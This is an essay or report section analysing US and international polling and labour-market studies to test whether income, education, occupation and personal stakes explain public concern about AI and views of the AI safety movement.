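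Later evidence points the same way, though some of it comes from interested parties. The Environmental Defense Fund reported in *This stereotype is holding back the environmental movement* (2018) that Americans picture environmentalists as white and college-educated, but that minority and low-income groups care more about clean air and water than the average middle-class white American. During George W. Bush's presidency, Gallup found that roughly equal shares of people at every income and education level described themselves as active environmentalists. Calling oneself active is much easier than joining an organisation, so this doesn't show that the organisations had changed.

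### The three charges against AI safety

The survey figures support the charge about the movement's composition, and more strongly than they did for environmentalism. Almost a third of the graduates surveyed attended one of the world's top 25 universities, so "above average" is an understatement. The charge still concerns education and upbringing more than wealth, since most members seem to earn modest incomes and the owners who sign statements or donate money are a small minority.

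The AI safety movement's makeup explains less than critics need it to. Effective altruists who pay for malaria nets went to the same universities as those who work on AI, and mostly share their race and politics. Class background can help explain why people join a movement that relies on calculation to decide how to do good, but not why some of them chose AI and others chose malaria. A critic would need to show that the ones who chose AI had more to lose from AI.

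The ideological charge is about how members' ideas serve their interests, so data on who the members are cannot establish it. Their priorities are better evidence. Of the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. A group whose ideas protected the owners of AI would be unlikely to ask for that. Respondents also broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people more than of money, a belief that suits those who train and hire them. Yet only 15 per cent picked technical safety research as one of up to three fields that most needed a big increase in resources, while advocacy and policy ranked highest. If self-interest shaped these answers, they favoured the policy specialists more than the engineers.

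Transformer quotes a harsher judgement from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the dominant discussion of AI safety "primarily serves the interests of technological institutions and stakeholders in high-income nations". The judgement may fairly describe which problems get attention. But the members' nationality and schooling are not enough to support it as a claim about motives, and the leaders' answers are some evidence against it.

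Whether the charge that AI safety policies hurt poor people holds up depends on the policy. A law that makes the largest developers test their models costs a poor household almost nothing, unless the developers raise their prices. A long ban on more capable systems might hurt poor people more, if those systems would have given them medical or legal help that richer people already buy from professionals, but it might also save the jobs of people with no savings. If the danger of extinction is real, preventing it would benefit the poor as much as anyone. So this charge, unlike the others, can't be settled without first deciding whether the warnings are true.

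## Public concern by income, education and occupation

Graduates dominate the AI safety movement, but most Americans who worry about AI have no degree. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 per cent over the same period.

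Almost the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when overall concern went from 38 to 52 per cent. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which looks like a general reaction to ChatGPT and the news about it. One class could still account for most of the increase, but Pew breaks this trend down only by age, so this can't be checked. Overall concern then stayed at about half from 2023 to 2026, but this hid opposite shifts by age. Concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64.

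Pew's latest income figures come from a separate survey in February 2026. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society and on them personally over the next twenty years. They sorted families into three income tiers after adjusting for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at $51,900 and the upper tier begins at $155,600. The researchers did not publish results by education.

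| Expected impact of AI (per cent) | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| On society: negative | 40 | 42 | 33 |
| On society: positive | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| On me: negative | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| On me: positive | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| On me: not sure | 27 | 16 | 11 |

The upper-income tier is the only one where more people expect to gain from AI than to lose. Lower-income and middle-income adults are almost equally pessimistic, so pessimism falls only near the top of the income range. Poorer adults are also much more likely to be unsure, which explains part of the gap in optimism.

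### Concern is nearly the same in every income band

The most detailed figures by class come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers from 19 to 23 March 2026 and spoke to 1,397 adults, 800 of them in work. They asked how concerned people were about AI without naming any danger, so the answers cover everything from fake videos to extinction. They also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The next table compares the results with answers to the same question about harm in Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,562 adults that April.

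| Group (per cent) | Very or somewhat concerned, 2026 | Very concerned, 2026 | More harm than good, 2025 | More harm than good, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 80 | 38 | 44 | 55 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 79 | 40 | 59 | 60 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 84 | 39 | 46 | 55 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 83 | 39 | 37 | 55 |
| Over $200,000 | 76 | 31 | 30 | 41 |
| Four-year degree | 86 | 39 | 36 | 51 |
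| No four-year degree | 77 | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| White-collar workers | not published | not published | 36 | 50 |
| Blue-collar workers | not published | not published | 54 | 59 |

The richest households appear slightly less concerned than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. A poll's margin of error is the most that chance differences in who is interviewed should move its result from the true figure in about 19 polls out of 20. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked. Quinnipiac's margin for all 1,397 adults is 3.3 points, which includes an allowance for the weighting that makes the sample resemble the population.

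Quinnipiac doesn't publish the size of its income bands. Suppose that a tenth of the sample, about 140 people, lives in households with more than $200,000. The margin for that band is then

3.3 × √10 ≈ 10.4 points.

If the lowest band holds three adults in ten, its margin is 3.3 ÷ √0.3, or about 6 points. The margin for the gap between two groups is wider than the margin for either of them, because chance can push them in opposite directions:

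√(10.4² + 6.0²) ≈ 12 points.

Concern is 76 per cent among the richest households and 79 per cent among the poorest, a 3-point gap that is too small to be evidence that the rich worry less. Expected harm is 41 per cent among the richest and 60 per cent among the poorest, a 19-point gap that is far larger than chance would normally produce. Even if the top band is only a twentieth of the sample, the margin of error for that gap would be about 16 points. Margins are slightly smaller for figures near 80 per cent, but even the widest difference in concern, 8 points between the second band and the top one, is probably within the range of chance.

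When eight in ten people give the same answer, groups have little room to differ. The share who are *very* concerned is a better measure of strong feeling. It is almost identical in the three lower bands and 8 or 9 points lower in the top band, a gap that may be real but is too small to be sure of with so few people.

In the poll, 86 per cent of graduates were concerned, against 77 per cent of non-graduates. Judging by how the two groups' figures average out, graduates were about a third of the sample, which puts the margin of error for this 9-point gap at about 5 points. The gap is the poll's clearest support for the idea that professionals are the worried class, but it comes entirely from people who were somewhat concerned. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to be very concerned, which is hard to reconcile with a dread of losing status.

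A small part of the gap between graduates and non-graduates probably reflects how much they know about AI. A quarter of people without a degree told Quinnipiac that they knew hardly anything about it, against 9 per cent of graduates. About 70 per cent of people who know hardly anything are concerned, compared with about 80 per cent of those who know more. If graduates and non-graduates with the same level of knowledge were equally concerned, the difference in knowledge would produce a gap of about 2 points. The remaining 7 or so points would have other causes, which could include status anxiety.

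### Expected harm falls with income

Better-off people may be as concerned about AI as anyone else and still expect it to do them more good. In the top income band, 52 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share in the lowest band. A patient can likewise be nervous about an operation and still expect to benefit from it.

The gap between income bands depends on the subject. On health care, 54 per cent of people in the lowest band expected AI to do more harm than good, against 29 per cent in the highest. On education, the figure was 62 per cent in both. Perhaps people who already have a good doctor imagine AI as an addition, while people who struggle to see one imagine it as a replacement. Quinnipiac didn't ask for reasons, so this is a guess, but it fits the answers to another question. When interviewers described an AI tool that had proved more accurate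 than a human at reading medical scans, 20 per cent of the lowest band still wanted to rely on a human alone, compared with 8 to 10 per cent in the other bands.

Occupation follows roughly the same pattern, with 59 per cent of blue-collar workers expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life, against half of white-collar workers. Only employed people answered questions about their type of job, and 39 per cent classed themselves as white-collar, 34 per cent as blue-collar and 25 per cent as something else. With around 300 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap is about 10 points, so a 9-point difference could be chance. But the gap went the same way in 2025, when it was 18 points, which strengthens the evidence for a real difference.

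The comparison also understates the difference, because women are more pessimistic about AI than men (61 per cent against 49), and Quinnipiac's figures imply that men make up nearly three-quarters of the blue-collar group but fewer than half of the white-collar group. If men and women differ as much among workers as in the whole population, that mix alone should make blue-collar workers about 3 or 4 points less pessimistic than white-collar workers. They are 9 points more pessimistic, so the gap between blue-collar and white-collar workers of the same sex is probably 12 or 13 points.

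Concern itself also varies more by gender than by class. About 87 per cent of women were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 73 per cent of men, a wider gap than any between income bands or between graduates and non-graduates. A theory that explains fear of AI by people's place in the economy should account for this gap, but the arguments from professional anxiety and from the interests of capital mostly don't.

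Quinnipiac also came close to asking directly about class interest, with a question on whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5 per cent of people in the lowest income band thought so, and 8 per cent in the highest. So the well-off are hopeful about AI, but few of them think its makers represent them. Graduates were more likely than others to say the leaders did not represent them, 54 per cent against 43, while people without degrees more often said they didn't know enough to judge. The Ehrenreichs described hostility to capitalists as typical of the professional-managerial class (PMC), and the graduates' answer fits that description, though about half of the lowest income band felt unrepresented too.

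### The better-off lost their optimism in a year

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. It rose by one point among households with incomes below $50,000 and by 18 points, from 37 to 55 per cent, among those with incomes of $100,000 to $200,000. The higher-income group had been much more hopeful than the lower-income group but became nearly as pessimistic. The share rose by 14 points among white-collar workers and by 5 points among blue-collar workers.

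This is the best evidence in any of the polls for Blix and Glimmer's argument that professionals fear AI as it starts to take over their skills. Over that year software got much better at the kind of work that white-collar employees do, and their opinion of it worsened fastest. The share of people without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent over the same period, which explains some of the general rise. It doesn't explain the white-collar shift, because the share of white-collar workers who expected more good fell from 52 to 43 per cent, while the same share among blue-collar workers rose from 29 to 32.

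White-collar workers lost confidence over the year but ended it still less pessimistic than blue-collar workers, who had never been confident. If professional anxiety were the source of public unease about AI, professionals should have felt it first and should still feel it most, but in these polls they became uneasy later than manual workers. A warehouse worker with software scoring his work, or a tenant whose application a program has rejected, may have had earlier reasons for pessimism.

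The trend is based on only two polls, and Quinnipiac calculated their margins of error differently. The 2.5-point margin published for 2025 omits the adjustment for weighting, which would raise it to about 3.1 points. The rise among white-collar workers is still probably larger than chance would produce, but smaller changes, such as the one among blue-collar workers, may not be. A third poll in spring 2027 would show whether professionals overtake manual workers, as Blix and Glimmer would expect, or level off at about the same point.

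### What other pollsters found

NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 26 per cent had positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent had negative ones, a net score of minus 20. Upper-class voters and men over 50 were the most favourable groups, each with a net score of plus 2. Smith doesn't explain how the pollsters defined upper-class, so the label could be based on income, self-description or both. Micah Roberts, one of the pollsters, told NBC that negativity toward AI falls as education rises.

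The NBC poll could have tested the class argument better than most polls, because it separates professionals and managers from other white-collar workers. NBC News (2026) describes a sample in which 23 per cent of voters were professionals or managers, 17 per cent other white-collar workers, 22 per cent blue-collar workers and 27 per cent retired. Professionals and managers are about as close to the professional-managerial class (PMC) as a telephone poll can get, and a subsample of 230 would give a margin of error of around 6 or 7 points. Smith reports the share of them who use AI but not what they think of it.

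Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 43 per cent had a favourable opinion of AI and 54 per cent an unfavourable one, but in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54 per cent were favourable. Women without a college degree were among the most negative groups, at 60 per cent unfavourable. Balara gives no comparable figure for men without degrees or women with them, so the effects of education and gender can't be separated.

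The overall level of pessimism depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. In the full results from Fox News (2026), 30 per cent thought that AI mostly hurt their own lives, 26 per cent thought it mostly helped, and 43 per cent chose a third option, that it didn't make much difference. A Quinnipiac poll a month earlier offered no such option, and 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The populations also differed, with voters in one poll and all adults in the other, but that is unlikely to account for the 25-point gap. It is therefore safer to compare rich and poor within a single poll than across polls.

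The direction of the gap is at least consistent. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* also records more favourable views among graduates, white-collar workers and households with over $100,000. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), from the medical research advocacy group Research!America, draws on four polls between August 2023 and January 2026. Graduates were likelier than others to see AI as a benefit to them, although they too had moved toward seeing it as a risk. The polls asked about benefits versus risks, so the results are closer to those from Quinnipiac's question about harm than to those from Quinnipiac's question about concern.

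By contrast, concern about AI's effect on the environment is higher among people with more education. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), reports that 41 per cent of Americans were at least very concerned about this effect. The figure was 45 per cent among graduates and 25 per cent among people who hadn't finished high school. Van Liere and Dunlap found a similar link between education and environmental concern in general, so graduates may be applying an older worry about energy and pollution to AI.

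### Holding other traits constant

Crosstabs compare groups that differ in many ways. Rich Americans differ from poor ones in age, are more often married and are more likely to have degrees, and any of these could explain a gap in answers between income groups. A regression estimates how much an answer changes with one trait among people who are alike in the other measured traits.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and used about 1,190 of them in the main analysis. They recruited participants from a commercial panel and matched the sample to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. The sample was not random, so participants may differ from other Americans in ways that matching can't correct. Participants rated their worry about eight possible outcomes from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The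 outcomes included fake recordings in an election, telephone scams, over-policing, losing a satisfying job, robots caring for the elderly, and robots becoming conscious. The average rating was 4.45, and election fakes worried people most.

With the other traits held constant, education had no clear link to concern. The estimate was −0.03 points for each step up the education scale, well within the range of chance. Concern rose slightly with income, as critics of the movement might expect, by 0.04 points per step. The median income category was $40,000 to $49,000, which suggests steps of about $10,000. If so, a household with $100,000 more income would score roughly 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. Women scored 0.27 points higher than men.

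The same people also rated whether they supported further development of AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and whether it would be good for jobs, health care and other areas. More educated participants gave more favourable answers to all of these questions, while income made no clear difference. So in this study, as in Quinnipiac's poll, graduates were no less worried about AI than other people but expected more benefit from it.

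The two sources disagree on income. Richer people were more hopeful in Quinnipiac's figures, but in the regression they were slightly more worried and no more hopeful. Part of the reason may be that Palm and colleagues held constant, among other traits, whether people had used a tool such as ChatGPT, whether they trusted science to solve problems, and whether they thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. All three were associated with less concern and more support. But a person's class may well influence whether they use AI at work or trust the people who build it. If high pay leads people to use AI more, and using it makes them more optimistic, a regression that holds use constant removes that effect of pay. The estimates therefore show what income and education add after accounting for these traits, and the full effect of class could be larger.

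Palm and colleagues also note that earlier research found consistent patterns for gender but not for education or income. Their survey is more than two years old and predates the shift among white-collar workers that Quinnipiac recorded, so a repeat might well find a different figure for income.

### Which predictions hold up

Quinnipiac's 9-point gap by education gives the argument from professional anxiety modest support, but the regression gives it none. On occupation, the argument fails for expected harm, because manual workers are more pessimistic than white-collar workers. Its defenders could fairly object that "white-collar" is too loose a label, since it covers surgeons, payroll clerks and sales representatives, and that the Ehrenreichs expected managers and engineers to differ from teachers and social workers. Nobody can test this objection until a pollster publishes opinions about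 AI for separate professions.

Polls provide little evidence about the views of technology capital. The Ehrenreichs put the ruling class at 1 to 2 per cent of Americans, which would be 14 to 28 people in Quinnipiac's sample, with a margin of error of more than 20 points. Two married engineers can easily have a household income above $200,000, so the top band consists mostly of well-paid professionals, not owners. This makes the band's optimism harder to reconcile with the theory of professional anxiety, because the people with the most professional standing to lose expect AI to do them good.

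The rival account, in which worry is a general mood that depends little on class, fits the polling on concern well but fits expected harm badly, since rich and poor differ there by 19 points. Pew, NBC and Fox also all found the better-off more favourable to AI. Class position seems to explain mostly who is hopeful about AI. People with money, secure jobs and good health care can reasonably expect to share in the gains, and people without them have less reason to. Critics who explain worry by what the worried stand to gain would find more support in the polls if they applied the same explanation to optimism.

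Ted Chiang's guess about Denmark is still untested, because these polls interviewed only Americans. Palm and colleagues cite a series of German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw smaller risks and greater benefits, but knowledge isn't the same as pay or job security. If Chiang is right, the gap in pessimism between warehouse workers and office workers should be narrower in Denmark than in the United States. The answers about health care would be the first to compare, because rich and poor Americans differ most on that topic and the two countries' systems differ most in that area.

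## Whether personal stakes predict views of AI

Richer Americans expect more good from AI than poorer ones do, as a class explanation would predict. But income bands are a crude measure of what a person could gain or lose from AI. If stakes shape beliefs, the people whose work AI threatens should worry most and the people who profit from it should worry least. Testing this requires identifying who is threatened and checking whether their views differ from other people's.

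### Whose work AI can do

The workers most exposed to AI are well-paid graduates, by the usual estimates. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from Morgan Stanley research, that nearly 70 per cent of workers in high-exposure jobs have a bachelor's degree, against about 10 per cent in low-exposure jobs. Median pay is $97,000 in the first group and $46,000 in the second.

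The bank's economists had published almost the same figures in May. *AI and the Economic Transition* (Gapen, Coffin and colleagues, 2026) took its exposure scores from an index that Felten and two co-authors published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The index matches ten AI applications with the abilities each occupation requires. Actuaries, accountants and budget analysts score high, while locksmiths and elevator repairers score low.

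A high exposure score means that AI overlaps with the job, which could be good or bad for the worker. An accountant whose software does half her work might lose her job or take on twice as many clients. Gapen and colleagues found only modest disruption so far, with unemployment in high-exposure occupations about 0.3 percentage points above normal after adjusting for the business cycle.

The investment firm Apollo Global Management measured exposure by what people already do with AI. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, and called an occupation highly exposed if those records showed AI helping with at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 of 321 occupations qualified. They employ 5.8 million people, nearly half of them customer service representatives. Edlich and Slok then estimated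 this equation for 2015 to 2025:

log(real wage) = α + β × (2023 or later × highly exposed) + occupation effect + year effect + error

The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, such as programmers earning more than clerks, and the year effect removes changes that hit everyone, such as a burst of inflation. β is then the extra change in pay in the exposed occupations. It was −0.067, so real pay there was about 6.5 per cent lower than if it had moved with pay elsewhere. The shortfall was about 10 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and under 3 per cent in the highest-paid quarter, where it could have been due to chance.

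On this evidence, the workers who have lost most to AI are badly paid, the opposite of what Morgan Stanley's figures suggest, but the result is fragile. It is based on eleven occupations, so each pay quartile contains only two or three. When Edlich and Slok raised the cutoff from half of an occupation's tasks to 60 per cent, the estimated loss fell to under 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. If AI use were cutting pay, the loss should have grown as the cutoff rose. The higher cutoff excludes statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects, so most of the original estimate must come from those four occupations, most of which are not badly paid. Real pay rose by 2.6 per cent for customer service representatives, by far the largest group.

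The two measures also rank occupations differently. Across occupations, the correlation between Felten's index and Anthropic's usage data is 0.55, so either one accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the other. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 17 per cent of medical secretaries used AI, although their exposure score predicted 61 per cent. Laundry workers used it about twice as much as predicted. A critic who explains somebody's fear by their exposure therefore has to name the measure, because the same person may count as exposed on one measure but not on another.

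AI can also change people's wealth, not just their pay. Lichtenberg reports from the Morgan Stanley research that the top fifth of American earners hold 87 per cent of directly owned shares and mutual funds. Their holdings are worth six times their annual pay, so by the bank's estimate a 4 per cent rise in their portfolio makes up for a 1 per cent fall in their pay. The bottom 40 per cent of earners own shares worth about one year's pay, so by the same ratio they would need a rise of about 25 per cent. A well-paid lawyer whose job is highly exposed to AI can therefore still gain overall if AI stocks do well.

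### Who fears for their own job

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked employed Americans how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete. The table shows their answers alongside those to three other questions from the same poll. The columns on people's own jobs and on using AI at work cover the 800 employed respondents. The other two columns cover all adults, except in the rows for white-collar and blue-collar workers.

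| Group (per cent) | Concerned AI may make own job obsolete | Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | Excited about AI | Use AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 70 | 35 | 32 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 30 | 72 | 29 | 11 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 32 | 76 | 35 | 27 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 31 | 71 | 36 | 41 |
| Over $200,000 | 21 | 63 | 52 | 62 |
| Four-year degree | 30 | 73 | 43 | 50 |
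| No four-year degree | 30 | 68 | 31 | 22 |
| White-collar workers | 32 | 71 | not published | 49 |
| Blue-collar workers | 22 | 73 | not published | 18 |

White-collar workers fear for their jobs more often than blue-collar workers, as the professional-anxiety argument predicts. But the 10-point gap is about as much as chance alone could produce between groups of this size, so the evidence for a real difference is borderline. The same share of each group, 9 per cent, is very concerned. Education makes no difference overall, though 12 per cent of workers without degrees are very concerned, compared with 7 per cent of those with degrees.

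The poll doesn't report how many of the workers who called their job neither white-collar nor blue-collar were concerned about it, but the other figures imply around 37 per cent, a higher share than among white-collar or blue-collar workers. They were mostly women, and many probably work in shops, care or other services. A theory about professionals and manual workers leaves out this group, which may be the most worried.

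The answers partly support Fong, who accused white-collar writers of mistaking their own problem for everybody's. Manual workers do seem less afraid for their own jobs, but 73 per cent of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, about the same share as white-collar workers.

Far more people expect AI to destroy jobs than expect to lose their own. Of every 100 American adults, 80 are concerned about AI and 63 have a job. About 19 of those with jobs worry that AI will make their job obsolete. Even if all 19 were concerned about AI for that reason alone, they would make up less than a quarter of the 80.

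A defender of the personal-stake explanation could add the 37 adults without a job, since students and jobseekers also have careers to protect. If all 37, including the retired, are concerned about AI for personal reasons connected with work, the total rises to 56, and the other 24 concerned people must have jobs that they are not worried about losing to AI. The real number of such people is almost certainly higher than 24, because this count assumes that retired people worry about their own employment.

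Asking workers about their current job may understate their personal stake in AI, though. A 22-year-old barista training as a paralegal could consider her current job safe and still fear for her career. Gen Z adults, born from 1997 on, fit this pattern. Only 26 per cent of those in work worried about their own job, but 81 per cent of all Gen Z adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. Other workers may underestimate their own risk. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, observed that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

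Even allowing for this, the groups that fear most for their jobs are not always the most pessimistic about AI in general. White-collar workers fear more for their jobs than blue-collar workers do but less often expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If fear for one's own job caused most of the pessimism, the groups should come in the same order on both questions, as men and women do. Women are more worried than men about AI generally, and among people in work, 39 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men were concerned about their own job, a wider gap than any between income bands or types of job.

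A poll reported by the news service The Center Square (2026) seems to have measured worry about jobs in general. It found that 70 per cent of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs, more than twice Quinnipiac's figure. But the poll covered all voters, employed or not, and 72 per cent of those aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, said they were concerned about their own jobs or those of others in the community. The overall result also matches the 70 per cent of adults who told Quinnipiac that they expected fewer jobs. Voters with less schooling were the most worried, and about 40 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school were very concerned. If the poll did measure general worry, it is further evidence that worry about work is at least as strong among people without degrees as among professionals.

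### How far self-interest shapes opinion

Political scientists had reason to expect a weak link between personal stakes and opinions long before anyone polled the public about AI. *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) examined whether Americans with a direct short-term stake in an issue held different views from everyone else. The issues were unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, which meant taking children to schools in other areas to end racial segregation. Self-interest had "very little effect" on either opinions or votes, while long-held attitudes, such as party loyalty and ideology, mattered much more. David Sears and Carolyn Funk later reviewed the research and came to a similar conclusion.

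Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban dispute that consensus in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*. They checked the standard claim that unemployed people don't favour policies meant to help them. In a large American survey, roughly three-quarters of the unemployed, but less than half of full-time workers, thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for people out of work. Over half of the unemployed and about a quarter of full-time workers wanted more spending on unemployment benefits.

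Self-interest evidently influences people's views of a policy when they know it would pay them money directly. Almost no AI policy offers such a definite benefit. An insurance clerk can't easily tell whether a testing law for large models would save her job, and she may not know whether AI threatens it.

Weeden and Kurzban also favor a broader definition of self-interest that includes gains to a person's group, future risks and non-economic goals. This would cover the trainee paralegal and a grandmother worried about her grandchildren's careers, and is closer to how people think about their interests. But as the definition broadens, almost any opinion about AI can count as self-interested. Class-position explanations of AI risk views have the same weakness. Weeden and Kurzban partly avoid it by predicting which traits should go with which opinions before they look at the answers.

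An experiment can test the link more directly by making a threat vivid and seeing whether opinions change. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed some participants news about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and others news about white-collar work, while a placebo group saw neither. Heinrich and Witko expected the news to make people want more regulation, especially when it concerned their own type of job. The average effects were modest, but participants who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, in the predicted direction.

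Personal stakes may predict views of AI mainly among people who understand the threat. These people are often educated, which would support the claim that professionals worry about AI for selfish reasons. But Heinrich and Witko measured support for regulation, and someone who wants rules to protect accountants' jobs need not think that AI will kill anyone.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best international evidence. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, but occupation again made no significant difference. If people wanted rules mainly to protect their own work, support should have varied with the kind of work they did. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about losing jobs are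 broadly shared.

They also showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The features varied at random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first.

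Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of elites with other respondents comes close to testing the professional class itself. They defined elites as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional occupation, which is nearly the professional-managerial class (PMC) without its poorer members. Elites had a weaker preference than other respondents for safety over innovation, and a stronger preference for government authority over company control. The professional-anxiety argument predicts the opposite on safety. The preference for government control fits the Ehrenreichs' account better, since professionals staff regulatory agencies. Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparison exploratory, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

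People who expected AI to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. This is the survey's clearest sign of a link between personal stakes and opinion. However, people who already fear AI may be more likely to expect it to affect them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Blix and Glimmer's explanation depends on professionals being especially attached to their rank. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about why they valued their jobs. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. About a third of workers valued their work mainly for its own sake, 26 per cent for pay and benefits, 23 per cent for the company of others, and 17 per cent for status. These shares were similar across income levels and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs. If professionals are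 unusually afraid of losing status, the reason is apparently not that more of them work for status.

Jacobs also asked how much guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs. Those who worked for status asked for the least, typically 60 per cent of their salary, while those who valued the work itself wanted 80 per cent. More than half of the status-seekers said they would start a business or look for another job. That suggests they think they can find status elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with dreading its loss so much that it feels like the end of the world.

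But Jacobs also has evidence that a threat to work can change political views. Among people who did not expect AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who worked mainly for pay were the most negative about its political effects. Among those who did expect harm, people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status became pessimistic more sharply and were more inclined to call the political system rigged. So fear about work seems to affect opinion most when people stand to lose more than a wage, which could apply to nurses and machinists as much as to lawyers.

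People lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI is dangerous, and self-interest may matter more when a choice is expensive. *Hands Off My Obamacare* (2020) applied this reasoning to Americans who had to buy health insurance or pay a fine. The nearest equivalent for AI would be workers who give up pay to win limits on it. Dockworkers gave up pay when they struck for limits on automation in 2024, although few of them would score high on Morgan Stanley's measure of AI exposure.

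### Optimism as a class view

Class may explain optimism about AI better than it explains worry. In the essay *AI optimism is a class privilege*, the web developer Josh Collinsworth (2025) wondered why so many colleagues were enthusiastic about a technology that alarmed him, and concluded that they "see themselves as the ones benefiting from AI". He argues that optimists have to feel that their jobs are safe, that nobody is copying their work, and that their children will not be the ones targeted with fake sexual images. He thinks this rules out most junior staff, contractors, illustrators and writers.

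Quinnipiac's figures are broadly consistent with his view. Only 29 per cent of people in the lowest income band were excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in the highest. The two middle bands were at 35 and 36 per cent, so most of the difference is between them and the highest band. The highest band was also the only one where noticeably fewer people feared for their own jobs. People in that band were the most likely to welcome an AI data centre in their community, at 41 per cent compared with 21 per cent in the lowest band, though more than half opposed one.

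Collinsworth's own case fits the theory badly. He writes that he has substantial privileges and that the optimists around him did not seem very different from him. He uses AI for coding but is still a pessimist. The difference between him and his colleagues may come from temperament, what he reads or, as he describes it, becoming a father. His argument could still be right about the average optimist, but it can't explain why two developers on the same salary disagree about AI.

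Seniority might predict views of AI better than class does. Research from IESE Business School covering 138 million workers, as Lichtenberg describes it, found that starting pay at AI-exposed firms fell most for junior roles and held steady or rose for senior ones. A junior programmer and her manager both belong to the professional-managerial class, but AI may be making the programmer poorer and her manager more productive. A pollster could test Collinsworth's claim by comparing the views of junior and senior people in the same profession.

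Another reason people with high incomes might be hopeful is that they use AI more. Among people in work, 11 per cent of the lowest income band use it in their jobs, against 62 per cent of the highest. People who use AI every day may learn what it is good for, or they may have started using it because they already liked it. Quinnipiac did not publish excitement separately for people who use AI at work, so its figures can't show how much of the gap in excitement between rich and poor comes from use.

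About 44 per cent of people who say they know a good amount or a great deal about AI are excited about it, against 12 per cent of those who say they know hardly anything. Richer people report knowing more. As a rough estimate, if excitement depended only on self-rated knowledge, about 34 per cent of the lowest income band and 39 per cent of the highest would be excited, a gap of 5 points. The actual gap between these bands is 23 points, so most of it has some other cause.

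People who say they know a great deal about AI are both more excited and more concerned about it than people who say they know less. Half of them are very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who say they know hardly anything.

Share ownership may also shape views of AI, and comparing age groups is one way to test this. Households headed by someone over 55 hold 79 per cent of directly owned shares and mutual funds, according to the Morgan Stanley figures that Lichtenberg cites. If owning shares made people hopeful about AI, older Americans should be the most excited, but 34 per cent of baby boomers are excited, about the same as the 35 per cent of Gen Z, who own very little. The test is imperfect because many older people own no shares and many have never used AI. Changes over time fit the idea better, since Pew found that concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 after 2023, while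 share prices were rising. A survey that asked people both what they own and what they think of AI would settle the question and be cheap to run.

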